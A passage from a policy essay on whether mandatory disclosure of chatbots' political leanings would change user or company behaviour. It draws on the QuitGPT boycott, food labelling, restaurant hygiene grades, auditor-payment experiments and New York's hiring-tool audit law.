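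Opinions of the companies have moved the other way. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's gap was 1 point, after a public fight with the Trump administration over military use of its models. Axios links the wider gaps to the change of president and the new president's enthusiasm for AI. Partisans seem to judge OpenAI largely by its dealings with Washington, which a measurement of ChatGPT's political answers would not cover.

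Elon Musk, who owns Grok, has campaigned harder against left-wing bias than any other chatbot owner, and he blames "woke" training data for the slant in rival models. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* reports that awareness of Grok rose by 7.5 percentage points to about 38%, while active use rose by only 1.5 points. The figures don't show whether the new users were conservatives, so it's unclear whether Grok's politics attracted them.

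### The QuitGPT boycott

Some users left ChatGPT for political reasons in February 2026. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe QuitGPT as a movement among left-wing organisers, prompted by political donations from AI companies and their executives. The movement grew much larger at the end of the month, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on a classified Pentagon network just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

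American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day on 28 February, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.

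These numbers are less dramatic than they sound. A 295% rise means about four times as many uninstalls as on the previous day. If one user in 1,000 deleted the app that day (an invented figure), about four in 1,000 did so on 28 February. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), the campaign mobilised more than 1.5 million people, though they may not have cancelled anything. Even if they all had, they would have been about 0.2% of the 700 million weekly users OpenAI had reported the summer before.

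In surveys taken afterwards, the market looked much as it had before. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 2,021 Americans conducted from 3 to 6 March, 31% said they had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% said they had used Claude. YouGov (2026) asked AI users which tool they liked most. Between February and July, ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 percentage points and Claude's rose by 0.8. Gemini's rose by 6.8 while Google was making it more prominent across its products. The boycott may have contributed to ChatGPT's decline, but most of the benefit did not go to Anthropic, which had turned the Pentagon down.

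QuitGPT was also a response to what a company did. ChatGPT's answers about taxes or abortion presumably did not change between that Thursday and Saturday. The people who left could easily understand the news, thought the deal was wrong, and had a rival that had publicly refused similar terms. Few people would feel as strongly about a chatbot that made the better left-wing case 58% of the time. But the episode shows that users can switch within hours when they are angry enough, so practical obstacles do not fully explain why so few do.

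It also suggests that partisans may care more about a company's donations and contracts than about its model's test scores. A law could require companies to publish their donations and contracts too, but that would be a different mandate. The boycott got a response out of proportion to the number of people who left. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that within days Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement, and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans.

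### What keeps users where they are

Many people never chose their chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, where the employer often decides which one. Other assistants come with a phone or a speaker. YouGov found that shop staff, drivers and other frontline workers were about twice as likely as office workers and professionals to prefer Apple's Siri, and suggested that this may be because it is easy to access. In the Pew survey, six in ten adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. Anyone who disliked the politics of those summaries would have to switch search engines.

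Politics is also a small part of what people use chatbots for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them, even counting requests such as help with a government form. Users asked for information or drafting far more often than they gave an opinion. People who let researchers publish their conversations may not be typical, but surveys also suggest that political use is limited. Only 13% of Americans get news from chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues. In Verasight's poll of 1,000 adults, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 47% of people aged 30 to 49 and about 65% of those over 65 said they never use chatbots to learn about politics.

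Zu's figure gives a rough idea of how much better a rival's politics would have to be. Suppose a user replaces one chatbot with another that gives better political answers but is slightly worse at everything else. The switch pays off only if

*3.9% × gain per political conversation > 96.1% × loss per other conversation*

so the gain has to be about 25 times the loss. A user who finds the new chatbot even a little clumsier at writing emails would need to care a great deal about its politics. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), ChatGPT's users rate its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for choosing it than better answers. Political slant is only one aspect of the answers, so it probably ranks lower still. The calculation does assume that people judge a chatbot conversation by conversation. Iyengar and Hahn's Republicans, who preferred Fox even for travel stories,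 might refuse to ask a left-leaning chatbot for a recipe.

Saved history is another reason to stay with a chatbot. If it remembers a user's job, family and unfinished projects, switching means explaining everything again. The history can also make the chatbot's politics more agreeable, because some assistants shift their answers towards the user's views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found this shift when ChatGPT had saved memories to draw on. Users with years of history may therefore find the least to object to in their chatbot's politics.

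These obstacles matter less to people who already use several chatbots, and many do. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 49% of adults use a chatbot and the shares who use each brand add up to 116%, so the average user has more than two. In Mexico, Seira and colleagues' interest-rate letter worked only on customers who also had a card at another bank. Similarly, a conservative who reads a label could keep ChatGPT for recipes and take questions about immigration to Grok.

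People who care most about politics have the most reason to do this. In a Reuters Institute survey reported by The Decoder, 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right used chatbots for news, more than people with less extreme views. Iyengar and Hahn found that the most politically interested voters were also the most partisan in their choice of stories about Iraq and race relations. If these are the people who act on a label, sorting is the more likely result. Sorting would be hard to detect in a ranking like YouGov's, which records one favourite per person, because the conservative with two chatbots might still name ChatGPT.

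## Whether companies change their products: food labels and restaurant grades

Few people read notices or leave a chatbot over its politics, so the best hope for disclosure may be that it leads companies to change their products. Food manufacturers and restaurants have had to display information for years, and researchers have studied whether they changed their products in response.

Calorie labels may only slightly change what people choose. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It estimates that people who see calorie labels select 11 fewer calories in a 600-calorie meal, a cut of 1.8%. They may also eat 35 fewer calories, but most of the studies behind that figure were short laboratory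 experiments. Clarke and colleagues think even the 11-calorie reduction could improve health across a population. Recipe changes by restaurants and manufacturers could matter more, but the review did not assess them.

### Warnings on Chilean cereal

In June 2016 Chile began requiring warnings on the front of packaged foods that exceeded set limits for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied what happened to breakfast cereal, using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers from 2015 to 2018 and the nutrition tables of 94 cereals before and after the law.

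The researchers first compared sales of cereals with and without warnings, allowing for price. Sales of the labelled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to the others and did not recover. How far sales fell depended on what people had believed about the cereals beforehand, which they estimated from a survey of 1,500 people in Argentina. Cereals that people had wrongly thought low in calories lost about 40% of their sales. Those already known to be high in calories lost some sales at first but regained them after about six months.

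Meanwhile, manufacturers changed their recipes. Of the 55 cereals above the 350-calorie limit in 2016, they had brought 13 down to the limit or below by 2018, and eight of those sat right at it. They also brought nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. This clustering near the limits, which economists call bunching, is good evidence that the warnings caused the changes, because a company that only wanted to sell healthier cereal would have no reason to stop at 350 calories. The average cereal, weighted by sales before the law, ended up with 11.5% less sugar and 2.8% fewer calories.

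Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market to separate the effect of shoppers changing what they buy from that of companies changing their recipes. They simulated the law three times, letting more things change each time, and expressed the benefit to shoppers, including health, taste and price, as a share of spending on cereal.

| What could change | Benefit to shoppers |
|---|---|
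| Purchases | 1.1% |
| Purchases and prices | about 1.0% |
| Purchases, prices and recipes | 1.8% |

By this estimate, over 40% of the final benefit came from new recipes. The simulation assumes the new recipes tasted the same as the old ones, so it overstates the benefit if they didn't.

A Chilean who never looked at a warning could therefore still end up eating less sugar. But manufacturers had a strong reason to change their products, because other shoppers were switching away from the labelled cereals. We can't infer from the Chilean law whether companies would respond to a label that hardly anyone reads.

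*Food Labeling Policies*, by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, looked at several food categories and found that Chileans cut their sugar intake by 9% and their calories by 6%. The effects varied between foods. Bunching just below the label thresholds was much more common in some categories than others, probably because some recipes cost more to change.

Regulators who want to influence manufacturers may need a stricter limit than those who only want to inform shoppers. In the cereal simulations, setting the limit below the most informative level gave manufacturers more reason to change their recipes. This cut sugar intake by an additional 38% and raised the benefit to shoppers by 20%.

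### Zero grams of trans fat

American food labels have had to list trans fat, which harms the heart, since 2006. *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) tracked 270 products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007 and were still on sale in 2011. Manufacturers had reduced the trans fat in 178 of them, or 66%. The average across all 270 fell from 1.9 grams per serving to 0.9.

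American rules let a manufacturer print "0 g" of trans fat on any product with less than half a gram per serving. Of the 178 improved products, 146 qualified for that label, but half of those still contained partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of artificial trans fat. Three of these were tested and contained an average of 0.3 grams per serving. At that level, someone who ate four servings a day would get more than a gram of trans fat from food labelled as having none.

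Only 32 of the 178 products improved without reaching the half-gram line, so manufacturers seem to have seen little point in a reduction that didn't let them put zero on the label. The decline in average trans fat also slowed, from 30% in the first year to 12% over the next two and 3% in the last. The products still above the line in 2011 averaged 1.9 grams, the same as the whole group four years earlier.

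The label doesn't account for all of these changes. Some local governments had restricted trans fat, and evidence of its harm was growing. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* found no empirical study that isolated the label's effect.

### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing a card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card.

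Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that average hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display a grade card. Scores rose by 3.3 points where display was optional, though owners there may have expected it to become compulsory. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Compulsory cards gave owners a financial reason to earn an A, raising revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and lowering it by 1% at C-grade ones.

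But scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient. Jin and Leslie checked this with hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which don't depend on how inspectors score restaurants. Admissions fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California, and customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall. Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

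Restaurant grading became the standard example of successful disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil used it as their model, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called it an "emblem of simplification". Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, dispute the health result. They collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964, whereas Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered only 1995 to 1999. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the years before the grades, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch. The outbreak was already subsiding when grading began. Northern California largely escaped it, so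 comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the grades look effective.

Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California and found an apparent effect of about the same size, even though no county there changed its grading policy in those years. When they compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect of grading disappeared.

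In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) still hold that there was a fall relative to the rest of the state, but accept that Los Angeles did not do significantly better than the rest of Southern California. They suggest that its grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues tested for this and found no significant sign of it. The egg outbreak seems a likelier explanation. However, so few people go to hospital with these illnesses that even a better-designed study could miss a substantial benefit, as Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged in an earlier version of their paper. It is therefore still unclear whether the grades improved health.

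Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures, which still suggest that grades gave restaurants a reason to score well and that scores rose. Without the hospital data, though, it is hard to tell whether scores rose because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives some reason to doubt the scores, since it found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

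Evidence from San Francisco is a little more encouraging. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% when the review site Yelp displayed hygiene scores. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants lowered purchase intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. But the alerts were based on inspectors' scores, so the drop in repeat alerts also depends on how inspectors scored the restaurants.

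These studies therefore support a weaker version of the claim that disclosure can help people who don't read it. Chilean manufacturers changed what they sold, and American ones probably did so partly because of the trans-fat label. But these labels were on the package, where customers could see them, and none of the studies tested a document that customers had to look for.

### What AI companies have changed

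A political score is more like a restaurant's hygiene grade than the sugar content on a food label. A laboratory can measure the sugar in cereal, and a lower number means people eat less sugar per bowl. A political score depends on the tester's judgment, so a company can improve its score without improving most of what users see.

AI companies have responded to criticism of their models' politics even without a disclosure law. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* reports that when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics". Meta blamed the training data available on the internet and said it wanted to remove the bias.

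Meta also published some results, which interest.co.nz reproduces. Llama 4 refused to discuss debated topics about 2% of the time, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok. Later that year, Llama 4 came last on Anthropic's test of matched requests. Anthropic is a competitor, but the two sets of results are compatible because Meta mainly compared Llama 4 with its own older model. Still, a buyer who had seen only Meta's figures would not have expected Llama 4 to come last.

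OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported better scores for newer models on tests they wrote themselves. Outside tests show less sign of a general move to the centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-playing scenarios and scored them from −100 for the most conservative values to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much that this was not clearly different from zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also still well to the left on the policy choices that Phan and colleagues tested.

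Grok is the model most likely to have moved, because the public saw it as left-leaning in 2025 and both of these 2026 tests placed it to the right of its main rivals. But the tests differ, so they can't show how far any model has moved or why.

### Fairer answers or better scores

The companies' own results may mean that scrutiny has made their models more even-handed. Companies have a commercial reason to want this. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, more users trusted the answers of models prompted to take a more neutral stance, according to Harrison. Editing a system prompt also costs much less than reformulating a cereal. Anthropic's latest result gives this interpretation some support. Mythos 5.1 treated more pairs evenly than its predecessor while refusing fewer requests, so its higher score can't have come just from declining to answer.

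Companies may instead be learning to pass the tests. Leslie raised a similar concern about grading American health insurers, warning that they might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

Suppose a model leans 10 points left on each of 200 topics, and a public test covers 50 of them. If the developer removes the lean on only those 50, the model's score improves from 10 to 0, but its average lean across all 200 topics is still 7.5 points. A label showing the 0 would report the test result accurately but still mislead users about the product, much like a "0 g" label on food that contains trans fat.

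Phan and colleagues' results are what one would expect if this were happening. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did far better on Anthropic's matched requests, which were already public, than on the new paired subjects that Phan and colleagues wrote. But the new test measures subtler faults, so a model whose developer had never seen the public test might show the same gap.

Researchers could check this by giving both tests to models that came out before Anthropic published its questions. If older models do about as badly as newer ones on the new test but much worse on the public one, developers have probably been training for the public test. A regulator could also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, though companies would then have to trust whoever wrote them.

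A fixed limit would create further problems. If a law required a warning on any model that leaned more than 10 points, a developer whose model scored 12 would have a good reason to bring it down to 9, but no reason to go further. A developer whose model scored 30 might do nothing, like the manufacturers whose products stayed well above half a gram of trans fat.

The Chilean results also suggest that a warning hurts a product most when it surprises people. Republicans and Democrats already see OpenAI's models as left-leaning, so the company might lose few users if a label confirmed this. If people believe a company's model is neutral, the company could lose more users from a warning and would have more reason to change the model to avoid one.

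Even a sincere attempt at balance can make answers worse. According to AI Magazine (2025), the LGBTQ rights organisation GLAAD complained that Llama 4 had begun to mention conversion therapy, which claims to change people's sexual orientation, in some answers. Major medical organisations have condemned the practice. A test that rewards a model for presenting both sides could encourage such answers unless its writers first separate disputes about values from questions the evidence has settled.

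### The government as a customer

Restaurant grades pressured owners because diners wanted clean kitchens. Chatbot users disagree about which political leanings they want in a chatbot, and few switch to another one, so the federal government may be the customer with the clearest political demands.

The administration says its aim is accuracy. Executive Order 14319 argues that the government should not buy models that sacrifice truthfulness to ideological agendas, and Vought's memo presents its two principles as a way to increase public trust in AI. As written, the neutrality principle would also apply to a developer that secretly gave its model a Republican slant. But the order's examples are less balanced, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology.

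Civil-society groups fear the rules will have the opposite effect. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in comments on GSA's revised contract clause. The four groups welcomed the clause's new safeguards for privacy and government data but asked GSA to delete the section on unbiased AI.

The groups object that the clause relies on terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how a developer should apply or measure them. That would leave the government largely free to decide which models comply. They warn that this could push developers to adjust their models to suit the political goals of whichever administration is in power. If a developer sells the same model to agencies and the public, the changes could affect everyone who uses it.

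Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) said Meta's announcement seemed to be more an effort to cater to the right's campaign against "woke" AI than an attempt at neutrality. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been trying hard to win favour with the administration. The purchasing rules can't have prompted the announcement, because Trump signed the order three months later. Outside researchers had also measured the left-wing slant that Meta described, so the company could have had both a political motive and a sound reason to correct the model.

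Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* says that chatbots have historically skewed liberal, sometimes deliberately, but that pressure to make them more conservative to please officials would be alarming and would undermine trust.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues. Answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, consistently supported the Chinese government, while the other models' answers mostly took the opposite side. Officials may have dictated DeepSeek's answers, but a model's answers can also reflect a government's position because of its training data. American developers have more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse their government, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, but refusing would be expensive for a developer that depends on federal contracts.

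If companies change their models' politics because they are under pressure to be even-handed, slants in both directions should shrink. If they are under pressure to please the current administration, left-leaning models should move right, right-leaning ones should stay where they are, and the pattern should reverse when the other party wins the White House. Grok 4.3 would be a useful case, because it tested right of centre on policy and did poorly on matched requests. If agencies objected to these results as readily as they would to a left-wing slant, the administration's account of its aims would be easier to believe. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because GSA's draft would generally let the government keep its benchmarks secret.

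## How audits and independent evaluations compare with company disclosure

A developer that publishes its own political score has usually written the questions and may have trained the model on similar ones. Readers could get the same kind of score from an audit or from an independent evaluator, such as a university or a newspaper. Independent evaluators take no money from the company and often have no more access to the model than a paying customer.

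| | Company statement | Audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Usually the company, though a regulator could | A university, newspaper, charity or think tank |
| Who chooses the test | The company | The law or a standards body, with the auditor filling the gaps | The evaluator |
| What access the tester has | Everything, including unreleased models | Whatever the company grants or the law requires | Usually the public product |
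| Who reads the result | Researchers, journalists and professional buyers | A regulator or buyer, and the public if someone publishes it | Researchers, and the public if the press covers it |
| What follows from a bad result | The company can fix the model or leave the result out | A fine, a lost contract or nothing, depending on the law | Bad publicity, which the company can dispute |

Company disclosure overlaps a little with audits and independent evaluations. Anthropic's 2025 test of six models was a company disclosure about Claude and an outside evaluation of Gemini, though by a competitor.

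Outsiders can measure a model's political leaning fairly well without special access, because it shows in the answers. But they usually can't tell whether the company intended it. They also can't normally test a model before its release, or estimate how often slanted answers occur in real conversations, as OpenAI did from its own traffic. An auditor could check all of this if the law made companies open their records.

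### What companies disclose by choice

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have tracked what AI companies disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers whether a company discloses a particular piece of information, such as the default system prompt of at least one product or the instructions it gives to the people who write its training data.

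The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and three others averaged 36. The researchers changed their criteria in 2025, so part of the fall may come from a harder test (Stanford University, 2025). But some companies did become less open. Fourteen companies sent the researchers a report on their own practices in 2024, and only seven did in 2025.

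None of the 100 indicators requires a political test. The index measures how much a company reveals, so a company with a heavily slanted model could still score 95. The index does show how far readers can check the tests that companies publish. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for anyone to repeat their evaluations. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlap with its training data, which readers would need to know to rule out training for the test.

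The index also provides some evidence on whether outside scrutiny changes companies' behaviour without a law. The average score was 37 in the first edition. For the second, the researchers asked companies for reports, and every company they had assessed before published new information. The average rose by 21 points but later fell almost to its original level, so any gain from publicity was short-lived.

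### Who pays the auditor

Most auditors work for the companies they check, which gives them a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters in Gujarat, an Indian state where certain heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

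The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment at 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

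Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported a reading within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut these false passes by 80%, to roughly 6% of audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants making most of the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator can close a factory or cut off its electricity and saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

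Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much central payment achieved by itself. They expect that the changes depend on each other. A factory could still bribe an auditor whose work nobody checks, no matter who pays the official fee. The auditors also reported to a regulator with the power to punish, so the experiment doesn't show whether publishing the readings would have reduced the factories' pollution.

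The yearly audits in Senator Blackburn's draft bill would be independent, according to MeriTalk. But if developers could choose and pay the auditors, the audits would be closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

A political audit could copy most of the new system. Repeat checks would be cheaper, because a second tester can put the same prompts to the same model without visiting a factory. They would catch an auditor who invented results but not one who picked flattering prompts, since political slant has no true level to measure, as smoke does. The law would therefore have to specify the prompts as well as how auditors are paid. Someone would also have to run the central fund and decide which auditors are eligible before they could be assigned at random. If a government agency did this, companies would suspect it of approving auditors for their politics.

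### Audits that employers had to publish

New York City has tried a different arrangement, in which companies pay for audits intended to inform the public. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has covered employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions. They must hire an independent auditor each year to check how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the tool.

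The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is their selection rate divided by men's, 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

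A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues can't say how many of the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule a human decision, and each employer judges this for itself. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is hiding something or has nothing to publish.

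The FTC's draft statement could lead to the same problem, because each company would judge for itself whether it had steered its model on purpose. A user who saw no notice would not know whether the company had no political aims or had kept quiet about them.

The audits that employers published were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that standard. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding the audit may have been sensible legal advice, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, while publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant win a much larger discrimination case.

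Selective publication can mislead the public about how often tools pass audits. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of their tools pass. If every employer with a pass publishes but only one in ten of the others does, the public sees 50 passes and 5 failures, which suggests a pass rate of 91% when the true rate is 50%. AI companies would create the same false impression if they could withhold bad political scores, and they would have a similar reason to do so if the scores could be used against them in a lawsuit or a contract dispute.

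Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results and made it impossible to see whether a tool had improved.

Many audits also left out applicants who had not stated their sex or race. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected all of them. The true rate for women is then 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.67. A political audit could make the same mistake by leaving out questions the model refused to answer. A model that refused mostly conservative questions might look balanced on the rest.

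Loose rules are part of the problem. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they leave each auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city did little to enforce the law. It relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them, let alone whether the law covers it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the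 right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

The law did change where at least one employer uses automated tools. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody audits the human recruiters who presumably do the work instead.

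Gujarat's reformed audits went to a regulator that could shut down a factory. New York's law relied mainly on job applicants to read and act on audits, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that they can't be expected to find or use the documents. Users would probably be no more likely to find or use a political audit that a chatbot company posted somewhere on its website.

### Outside tests of political leaning

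Independent evaluators don't need a company's permission to publish an unfavorable result. Several tested chatbots' politics in 2026, most of them apparently as one-off projects.

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes how, in February and March, researchers in Denmark gave models from several developers the statements that Danish voters use to compare themselves with candidates. In May, Forum AI released a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That figure is alarming but is weak evidence of political leaning, because an answer with a poor source counts the same as a partisan one.

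The Washington Post ran its own test in June, using political questions that researchers had designed. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, found clear leanings that can conflict with the companies' promises. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides, according to the summary by Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*

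Academic groups add many more tests, including those by Phan and colleagues and by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. But once researchers publish a paper, they have little reason to repeat the test on the next model. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put their survey results on a public website. Polarization Research Lab says in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) that the site should alert users to possible bias, but Hall considers the survey too expensive to repeat regularly.

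Models now change faster than most of these projects can follow. The transparency index took a year to produce, and its December 2025 edition assessed OpenAI on o3, although GPT-5 had come out that summer. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares what developers report about their models, now has cards for eight later OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to Astra.

Tracking AI, a site by the data journalist Maxim Lott, automatically gives chatbots the Political Compass test and updates the results as the models change. This makes it more current than the university studies, but a quiz can miss how a model handles ordinary requests.

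Companies have the advantage of being able to test a model before release and publish its score the day it comes out, as Anthropic does in its system cards. An outside group could do nearly as well with a fixed set of prompts and a model to grade the answers. It would mainly need steady funding and quick access to each new version. No organisation seems to have taken this on for political leaning across all the main chatbots.

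### Who acts on the results

Outside tests sometimes reach more people than a system card does. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that the Washington Post's article "went viral". Readers did not have to look for the result or know that a test existed.

Most of them, however, would have learned of it from the news, perhaps weeks before they next asked a chatbot about politics. No study seems to have checked whether they then used ChatGPT differently. The NewsGuard experiment gives some reason to doubt that they did, since independent ratings shown in people's own browsers barely changed what the average person read.

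What users learn also depends on who reports the results. The National Pulse, a right-wing outlet, presented Tracking AI's scores under the headline *AI Political Bias Tracker Reveals All Major Models Are Economically and Socially Leftist*. The article covered models such as Google's Bard, which Google renamed long ago, but someone who finds it today could easily think it describes current chatbots.

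A professional buyer, such as a government department, has more time and power to act on a result than an ordinary user. Companies may also be more open with such customers. The three highest scorers on the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The index doesn't show why, but a bank or a ministry has more power to demand documents than someone with a free account.

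Buyers often fail to use this advantage, though. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a fact sheet that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to fill in. Its 23 questions include how well the system performs. Of 39 completed sheets, 21 contained no performance results. Others contained claims that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on publicly available data.

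In interviews, several vendors described the sheet as a chance to advertise. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it, which makes sense because the completed sheets are public and work as a catalogue. Some officials weren't looking for technical detail, and both groups accepted that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret it. The group that collects the sheets mostly checks that vendors have answered every question and leaves each government to judge the answers.

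The sheets still helped start conversations. Officials could ask about vague answers, and vendors sometimes revealed more once they trusted the agency. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend that governments combine the sheets with tests or outside evaluations.

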